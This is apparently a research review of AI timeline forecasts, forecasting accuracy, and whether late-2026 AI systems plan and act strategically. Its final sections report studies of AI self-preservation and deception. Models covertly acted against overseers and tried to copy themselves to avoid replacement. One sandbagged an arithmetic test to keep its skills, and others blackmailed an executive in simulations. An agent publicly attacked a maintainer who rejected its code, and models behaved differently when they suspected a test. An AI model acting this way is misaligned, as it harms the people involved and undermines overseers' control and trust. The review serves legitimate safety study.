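The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* had put a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with a model that put the automation of coding three to five years later, mostly because it predicted less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028,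 and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo (2026) said the dates moved because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the group expected. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of what an Automated Coder would need to do, from software tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one.

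The dates moved only slightly earlier in August. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo was struck that he got much the same date for the Automated Coder whether he extrapolated the length of the coding tasks AI can do, the speed-up that engineers get from AI, or the revenue of AI companies. These estimates are less independent than they look because he chose the parameters for all three, although he did so without working out the results in advance.

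Lifland and colleagues then took METR's report on Anthropic to imply that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They estimated that this put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on that measure, although in August they had judged that events were moving at only 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

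They used several methods to estimate from the new evidence when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending the growth in the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report from AI gives mid-2028, and extending the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. The median moved later when the simulations also had to show a smaller speed-up in May. The methods agree fairly well, but they all depend on data from one company. If METR or Anthropic's staff have overestimated the speed-up, most of the dates will be too early.

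The group's overall November forecast is 2027, and it expects the danger to arrive before AGI. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on course to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training it.

### Early markers and late ones

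The forecasts by people who dated more than one milestone line up roughly as follows.

| Forecaster | Earlier marker | AGI, or close to it | Later marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | APS systems by 2070: 80% | AGI by 2070: 40% | — |
| Cotra, spring 2026 | AI research parity: early 2030 | — | AI production parity: mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | AI research parity: early 2031 | Beats top experts at remote work: second half of 2034 | Parity in the AI supply chain and war: late 2034 |
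| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks: 35–65% before 2028 | — |

Markers that forecasters consider necessary for danger, or an early stage on the way to it, tend to come before AGI. Markers that nearly guarantee that AI could take over tend to come after AGI, but the evidence for this is thin. Greenblatt's last two dates are almost the same, and Cotra places something like general learning ability between research supremacy and production without calling it AGI.

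Much of the pattern comes from how people write definitions. A necessary condition has to be loose enough to include every dangerous system, which is why Carlsmith accepts a few powerful skills in place of general ability. To write a sufficient condition, people have to add whatever a takeover might lack, usually factories, robots and weapons. Most definitions of AGI cover only mental work, so there is a period of building between AGI and a system that meets a sufficient condition. The length of that period depends on who is right about robots in the debate between Cotra and Lee.

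The order can also differ. A sufficient marker could come before AGI if a few outstanding skills were enough to seize power. AGI could come first if its definition were undemanding. For example, the four conditions that Metaculus uses might all be met before AI does half the useful work at an AI company. AI research parity is also not strictly necessary for danger, since a small group might stage a coup with AI that had not reached it.

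For a government that wants precautions in place before AI could become dangerous, the date of AGI is probably too late a deadline. That date may also be several years too early as an estimate of when AI could run the world without people.

### How AI forecasts have fared

None of these milestones has a settled outcome, so nobody can score forecasts of them directly. Forecasts of easier things, such as benchmark results and revenue, have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

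Todd includes his own mistakes in his October 2026 scoring. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. Most of his fellow panelists predicted less progress. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also underestimated progress on a competitive programming test, predicting 23% by the end of 2026 when AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

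The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which many people considered wild, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's rule of thumb is that when the head of an AI company promises something in six months, it arrives in six to eighteen.

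Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for the end of that year were mostly close. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Carlsmith counts hacking among the skills that give power, so the largest error was on the ability that matters most to his definition. But one benchmark is not enough to show that people underestimate dangerous skills in particular.

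Cotra's record is similar. In January 2026 she predicted that by December the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a model had already reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The plausible range for that measurement was wide, from about 5 to 66 hours.

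Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP and employment by now. So people have underestimated what AI can do, but not how quickly it changes the economy. This suggests milestones that depend on ability, such as APS systems and research parity, will arrive earlier than people forecast before 2026. It gives less reason to expect milestones that depend on robots and factories to arrive earlier.

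The superforecasters' 40-point gap between APS systems and AGI may also be smaller today. They belong to the group that Todd found slowest, and their figure for AGI by 2070 would probably be higher now. Their figure for APS systems was already 80%, so it could rise by at most 20 points. If they now gave 95% for APS systems and 75% for AGI, the minimum chance of having APS systems without AGI would fall from 40% to 20%.

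### Revisions since the spring

Cotra and Greenblatt gave their medians before METR's report. In August 2026, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra checked ten predictions she had made in January about particular tasks. AI had solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad and completed a Pokémon game. It had not managed to plan a wedding, and she still could not point to an AI that had organised a child's birthday party from start to finish. Overall, she judged that AI was becoming able to do such tasks 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

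She didn't automatically raise her odds on extreme milestones as a result. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Several people whose views she respected had also told her that her forecasts of those milestones were already too bullish.

By November she was more alarmed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She estimates in three steps how much faster researchers must be working for the overall pace to double:

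1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of the work, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.
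3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, perhaps ten times as much.

She notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar speed-up of about twelve times. All three steps use rough assumptions, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. If AI keeps speeding up its own improvement, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, which would put everything on her spring list much earlier than she had it.

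Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months of November 2026, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also reports that there are many sceptics.

If Christiano is right, takeover could become possible at about the time Lifland and colleagues expect AGI, and the order of the milestones would matter much less than it did in the spring. A government that waited for AI research parity as its warning might have had a year or two to respond under Greenblatt's forecast, but might have only a few months under the November forecasts, including the time it took to find out that parity had arrived.

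## Do today's AI systems outperform experts and plan their actions?

Some forecasters now think AI could become dangerous within months. If they are right, present systems should already have some of the properties that would make AI dangerous. In 2021, when GPT-3 was among the best language models, Carlsmith judged that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. His judgement may be out of date, because the best models now work as agents that use a computer for hours or days at a time. There is now much new evidence on advanced capability and agentic planning.

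To have advanced capability, a system must outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power and automate those tasks almost fully. A high test score does not establish this, because an AI might beat every expert at solving a given problem while people still choose the problem, supply the equipment and decide whether the answer is useful.

### Scientific research

The most impressive results are in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, followed a day later. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP,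 according to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Experts had failed to solve these problems for decades, so AI has outperformed the best humans at proving at least some theorems.

Proving theorems suits AI unusually well because the problem is already stated and a computer can check the answer. It also gives an AI little power by itself. Most scientific research involves choosing what to investigate, paying for experiments and judging results that no program can mark right or wrong.

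METR tested some of this judgement in November 2026. It asked models to design new AI tests that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models' designs were improving. METR rated those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

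AI companies describe a similar division of labour in their own research. In September 2026 *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. In the same month METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought, with some uncertainty, that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

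Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark doubts that AI research needs much inspiration. He argues in *Automating AI Research* that the field mostly advances when people make a working system bigger, see what breaks and fix it. An AI without radical ideas could do that, though more slowly than one that had them. Clark puts the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. If he is right, weak judgement may delay full automation much less than METR's results suggest. But choosing which fix to try also takes judgement when each attempt uses a lot of computing power.

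### Engineering and paid work

AI has come furthest in software. When researchers introduced SWE-bench in late 2023, the best model solved about 2% of its real programming problems. Clark reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9% in 2026. He also cites an Anthropic test in which a model must speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos Preview made the training 52 times as fast on average, while a person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

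In his spring 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes giving AI agents two software projects that he thought would each take people between 3 and 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance and then left the agents mostly alone. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on these projects. One of the resulting programs matched or nearly matched a commercial program in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features.

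Agents do much worse on ordinary work inside companies. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving running models efficiently. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

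The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs. It measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients paid to do them. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues found that the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, the best agent was Claude Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

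This is extraordinary progress, but the index compares AI with a competent professional, while Carlsmith asked for a comparison with the best in the world. Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly three projects in five, so an agency that replaced its freelancers would need someone to find and redo the failed projects. All of this work also happens on a computer. The space station in Garfinkel's example is as far from full automation as it was in 2021 if one counts the physical work.

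### Hacking, persuasion and strategy

Hacking is probably the task on Carlsmith's list where AI comes closest to meeting the definition. Mythos reportedly found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which suggests that it can beat experts at finding flaws, since experts had examined that software for years. Greenblatt tested agents on finding flaws in fairly well-defended targets and using them to break in. He found the agents quite good at working alone, especially with some supporting software, and thought this was partly because they know so much about the field. The break-ins to real systems during Anthropic's security tests are further evidence that these skills work outside artificial exercises.

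Whether hacking is almost fully automated depends on what counts as hacking. An agent can find a flaw and exploit it without a person directing each step. Taking down a defended country's power grid, and keeping it down while engineers try to restore it, is a much longer task, and a few successful break-ins do not show that AI can do it alone.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A chatbot holds the whole conversation itself, so persuasive conversations are automated in a way that engineering projects are not. The rest of a campaign is less automated. Researchers recruit their participants, whereas a political movement has to find its audience and keep its attention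 against rivals. It is also much harder to persuade an officer to join a coup than to persuade a stranger to donate.

There is much less evidence about business and military strategy. The best-known success is Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league. That is strong play, but not better than the best humans, and the game has only seven players and a fixed set of rules. In business, only a year ago Cotra complained that an AI could not run a vending machine at a profit.

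Strategy may be among the last skills at which AI outperforms experts, because a company cannot try a thousand versions of a merger and keep the one that worked. Mathematics was among the first because an AI can make many attempts at a problem and check each one. The delay in strategy is little comfort, though, because under Carlsmith's definition an AI that was excellent at hacking and persuasion would qualify even if it ran a company badly.

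The best systems of late 2026 already have advanced capability on a generous reading, since they outperform experts at finding software flaws and at one-to-one persuasion and can do both without help. They do not have it on the stricter reading that Garfinkel suggested, where the task is the whole job. Carlsmith's wording supports the stricter reading, because he wanted systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and an AI that needs people to choose its targets and fix its mistakes has an obvious weakness. Systems are getting closer to meeting the stricter reading.

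### How METR measures the length of tasks

The most widely used evidence about planning is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest, such as picking the right kind of file from four names, took a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took about an hour, and some tasks took eight hours or more. METR recorded more than 800 attempts by people with relevant skills, totaling 2,529 hours, and then ran 13 models released from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks.

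It then fitted a curve to each model's results. In its simplest form the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the horizon and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which makes β about 0.86. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds four times in five on eight-hour tasks, and nine times in ten only on tasks of about three hours.

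Clark lists the best horizon in each year up to early 2026. The last figure below is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which describes the update METR published in November.

| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
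| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or about tripled each year. Faisal reports that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year.

These figures are less precise than they look. METR had nearly run out of tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do, so in November it added much longer ones. It mostly estimated how long these tasks take people instead of measuring it. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

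*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at one working week could then be about two days or more than two weeks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and a steady doubling can hide large changes in how fast AI is improving.

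### Easy checking and messy work

A long horizon is some evidence of planning, since an agent that loses track of what it is doing will rarely finish a week's work. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and to models adapting better to their mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. But an agent can finish a long task either by working out in advance what each step will lead to, or by trying something, seeing whether it worked and trying again.

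Greenblatt's results suggest that agents rely heavily on trial and error. In the spring of 2026 he estimated that their time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, and need no new ideas, than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times longer. The agent writes many tests for the program, then keeps changing the program until it passes. A bad decision does little harm because a failed test will expose it. Easy checking also helps in training, because companies can automatically reward a model on thousands of such tasks. Epoch AI found the same pattern in different measures, with the recent acceleration in AI progress concentrated in programming and mathematics.

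Carlsmith expected useful AI to plan, reasoning that many valuable tasks leave little room for trial and error. So far, agents have done best on tasks that leave the most room for it. A program that only tried things and kept what worked could build a good deal of software with very little foresight. Greenblatt's agents did more than that, since they wrote their own tests and divided up the work, but he found that they chose badly when deciding what was worth doing. On a research task that needed good ideas, they spent most of their effort on small adjustments and made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress.

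The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks the benchmarks have badly misled forecasters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published on tasks their own employees give to AI. By his figures, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. The gap grew between June and October 2026.

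Part of the gap comes from how METR defines task length. Its tasks come with full instructions, and the people whose completion times set the task lengths were seeing the tasks for the first time. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own software as the people who maintained it. A task that is a week long on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee only a few hours.

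An 80% standard is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the requests employees make were impossible, an AI would have to complete 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. On METR's curve, the task length at which an AI succeeds 94% of the time is about a twenty-fifth of its 50% horizon, compared with about a fifth for 80%. If 20% of requests were impossible, the AI would have to complete all the rest, and no task would be short enough for that.

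Naam still has a strong point. OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and METR's working week is at least ten times as long. Impossible requests have much less effect on a 50% standard. In the spring, Greenblatt estimated that company tasks and METR's set differed by a factor of only two or three, and he didn't think the difference was growing quickly. Unless the models OpenAI measured were much weaker than the best ones, he was too optimistic, and the automation of real work will probably arrive later than forecasts based on METR's chart.

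### Do models pursue goals?

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't fully use the skill it has. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. For example, to build the tallest possible tower from blocks whose measurements are unreliable, a model must measure each block enough times to choose the right ones. They measured a model's ability at the parts of a task, such as estimating a block's height, and calculated how well it would do at the whole task if it used those abilities fully. The further the model's real result falls below the calculated one, the less fully it is directed at the goal.

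Most models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short. Each model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and telling it to try harder helped only moderately. The consistency suggests that the test measures a real trait, and that models had it to different degrees by early 2025. This fits Carlsmith's view that agency comes in degrees better than the view that a sharp line separates agents from tools.

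In early 2026, Greenblatt saw a similar weakness in Claude Opus 4.5, which often skipped large parts of a long task. The agents tended to treat the work as finished before trying anything difficult, and he had to remind them which measure of success mattered most. Carlsmith's 2024 framework illustrates this failing with a person who resolves to go to the gym and then doesn't. An agent with this weakness makes plans, but it would be unreliable at carrying out a conspiracy.

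### Looking for plans inside the network

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model plans ahead, so some researchers examine the network's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented words that would rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit", and it then wrote a line that led naturally to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

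The intervention makes this strong evidence because it shows that the representation of a future word helped determine the words before it. The model represented an outcome and chose steps that would reach it, which is what Carlsmith means by planning, though only on the scale of a single line of verse. This doesn't show that the model can plan ahead over a week of work.

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with its usual search through possible moves switched off. Although the network chose its move in one pass, its internal activity represented the best move it could make two turns later, and interfering with that representation made it play worse. At least one network with fixed settings therefore considers future moves, which bears directly on Garfinkel's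 doubt that such a network could plan. However, it learned to do so in a game with exact rules and with an enormous amount of practice.

### The sceptics' evidence

Researchers in automated planning have long used simple puzzles to argue that language models do not plan. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving one block at a time. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that the best ordinary language model solved about 63% of a standard set of problems. When they replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words but kept the puzzle's logic the same, every ordinary model scored below 5%. Strange names should not make such a large difference to a system that has worked out the effects of each move, so these models were probably relying on familiar examples.

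OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 98% of the standard problems and 53% of the renamed ones, but only about 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025), Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA, a well-established planning program. Renaming still made GPT-5 perform worse, but the drop was smaller than for earlier models. As of 2026, the scores below 5% describe systems that are long out of date, though the remaining drop suggests that familiarity still helps.

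Weak judgement is now the better objection. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not find an upper limit to its abilities. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. Choosing an aim and noticing which facts matter are parts of planning, and being better at carrying out instructions does not make up for weakness in them. Greenblatt thinks judgement is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general skills, perhaps because it depends more on the slower part of model training.

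Another objection is that the planning happens outside the model. Developers often run a model inside software, called scaffolding, that breaks up the job, stores notes, starts more copies of the model and sends unfinished work back to it. Greenblatt's best results depended on such software, and he thinks it matters more for longer tasks. Cicero was an extreme case, since a separate planning program chose its moves while the language model handled the negotiations.

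This objection counts against the claim that language models plan, but not against the claim that AI systems do. Carlsmith allowed for a planner made of many parts, as long as people are not significant parts of it. Greenblatt expects that 15 minutes of human advice for each day of the agents' work would help a lot, because the agents make mistakes that are obvious to someone who barely knows the project. That advice may be an important part of the planning even though it is a small part of the work. Clark points out that an agent can now supervise other agents, so models have begun to do some of what the scaffolding and its human author used to do.

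### Which of the conditions for planning are met

Today's coding agents meet the condition that a system make and carry out plans. They divide a project into steps, perform them and revise them when a test fails, on tasks that would take people days. A written plan is weak evidence by itself, since a model could write one and then ignore it. But on well-specified software, the best way to predict an agent's next action is to assume it will try to make the program work, and Carlsmith requires only that an agent be predictable in this way.

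Today's AI agents meet the condition that plans serve an objective within a task, but only weakly beyond it. The objective usually comes from a person. Carlsmith permits this, and he also permits planning that stops when the task ends. The evidence that these agents stop early and use only part of their abilities makes it harder to predict how they will pursue a goal, especially on long tasks. Carlsmith does not require an agent to pursue its objective with full effort, so this evidence affects how dangerous such an agent would be more than whether it meets his definition.

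Most of the remaining dispute is about the world model that AI systems use to plan. In programming and mathematics, agents can predict the results of their actions well enough, or easily check them. Their predictions are often poor when they choose a research direction or decide what a client really needs, and nobody has shown that they would do well in a novel situation where they had only one chance.

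Carlsmith made this condition easy to meet, however, since he counted AlphaGo and self-driving cars as planners. If those qualify, it would be hard to exclude an agent that can build a large program over several days. The sceptics have good evidence that AI plans worse than capable people in many kinds of work. That is a reason to expect less from a takeover attempt by present systems, but not a good reason to say that they don't plan.

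## Do today's AI systems understand power and act on it?

Today's systems make and carry out plans, at least in work they can check as they go. Carlsmith's remaining condition is strategic awareness, which requires a model to use what it knows about power and its own situation when it decides what to do. This is easy to confuse with merely having the knowledge, such as being able to explain why a machine can't finish its job after someone switches it off, or knowing that it is an AI and that somebody is testing it.

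### Correct answers that don't change the plan

Leading models can explain coups and shutdown well, as expected given how much people have written about both. But a model that gives the right answer may still not act on it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a clear example involving knowledge of harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they returned to a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had been about to submit malicious code to a stranger's software project. They restarted the model from that point many times. In some runs they let it carry on, while another program simulated the internet's responses so that nobody came to harm. In others they asked the model whether the attack would hurt a real person. They also added up to 16 pieces of information to its working notes,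 suggesting or stating that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but it kept attacking in all 25 runs with all 16 additions. Five other models also often attacked in conditions where they said that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the owner was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

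If models can leave a fact about harm out of their plans, they can do the same with facts about power. So a high score on questions about coups or shutdown is weak evidence of strategic awareness.

### Does a model know its own situation?

Situational awareness has been easier to measure. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) tested 16 models on a dataset of more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some questions tested whether a model could recognise text it had written or predict its own behaviour. Others tested whether it could tell a developer's test from a real user's request, or follow an instruction that depended on knowing what it was. All the models did better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell far short of people on some tasks. Models trained as assistants did better than the same models before that training, although they had no advantage on tests of general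 knowledge. Assistant training therefore seems to teach a model about its situation.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models could use such knowledge. Eleven tests measured how well a model reasons about itself, its surroundings and its deployment, and five measured how well it reasons about oversight and how to get around it. No leading model of the time reached a level that worried the researchers. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument gives no reassurance about a model that passes, though such a model might have the ability and no inclination to use it.

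Models have since become better at recognising tests and, in at least one case, less likely to mention them unprompted. AISI asked two Claude models after each exercise about the context they had been in. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11% to 2.3%.

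Järviniemi and colleagues saw a similar difference in Mythos 5 when they gave it simulated hacking challenges that were really alignment tests. Its reasoning raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but when asked what the challenges were for, it said 45% of the time that testing alignment was at least part of the purpose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was far more suspicious. Its reasoning correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others.

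Such percentages depend on the test as well as the model, since some tests look much more artificial than others. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures both how well a model recognises tests and how recognisable a particular test is.

Models also sometimes mistake real work for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in 0.76% of its internal use, a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation. At that rate, a company that runs millions of tasks would see thousands of cases.

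A model comes closer to strategic awareness when it acts on the knowledge that it is being tested, though the knowledge alone is not enough. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less inclined to say it was being tested, it sometimes became more likely to misbehave. At least some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on what it believed about its situation.

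### Experiments in which agents protect themselves

The best-known early evidence that models can use such knowledge in their plans came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024), Meinke and colleagues gave models a goal and a set of files. In some scenarios the files showed that the developers planned to replace the model, or that their goals differed from the one it had been given. Five models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each acted covertly against their overseers in at least one of six scenarios.

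The rates were often low. When o1 was strongly instructed to pursue its goal and learned that its overseers stood in the way, it acted against the oversight about 5% of the time. When it learned that it would be replaced, it tried to save a copy of itself about 2% of the time. But afterwards it kept up the deception in over 85% of follow-up questions.

In one scenario, researchers gave models arithmetic problems along with a document describing the consequences of their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when it had a reason to do well, but 34% when the document said that a high score would lead the developers to remove its skill at arithmetic. The problems were no harder, so the model must have used what the document said about its future. It was planning around what people could do to it, though only over the length of one test.

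Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues, produced much higher rates. The study gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Models almost never resorted to blackmail when nobody threatened to replace them and the company's aims matched their own. In one experiment, an explicit instruction not to do such things cut the rate from 96% to 37%.

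Blackmail takes some understanding of power, because the blackmailer has to see that a threat to reveal a secret will change what its owner does. But the researchers had written the scenario so that the secret was readily available and there were few better options. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed far less often when its reasoning included a statement that it was in a test (6.5%) than when it included a statement that the situation was real (55%). The belief may not have caused this difference, since the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

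Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations on models from six developers to look for substantial misbehaviour by agents. It also described a case that no researcher had staged, in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This resembles the blackmail experiment because the agent used a person's reputation to try to get him out of its way.

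Other experiments have found much less evidence of such behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed case, although two Claude models often refused to do some of the work. The study varied how much freedom the models had and whether they faced replacement. All the models struggled to tell the scenarios from real use, which makes it less likely that they behaved well only because they suspected a test. However, the study covered only one kind of job, and its scenarios put less pressure on the models than Anthropic's did.

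### The comparison with ape-language research

In the 1960s and 1970s several teams tried to teach sign language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", admirers thought she had invented a new word. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then studied video recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers' latest signs to get what he wanted.

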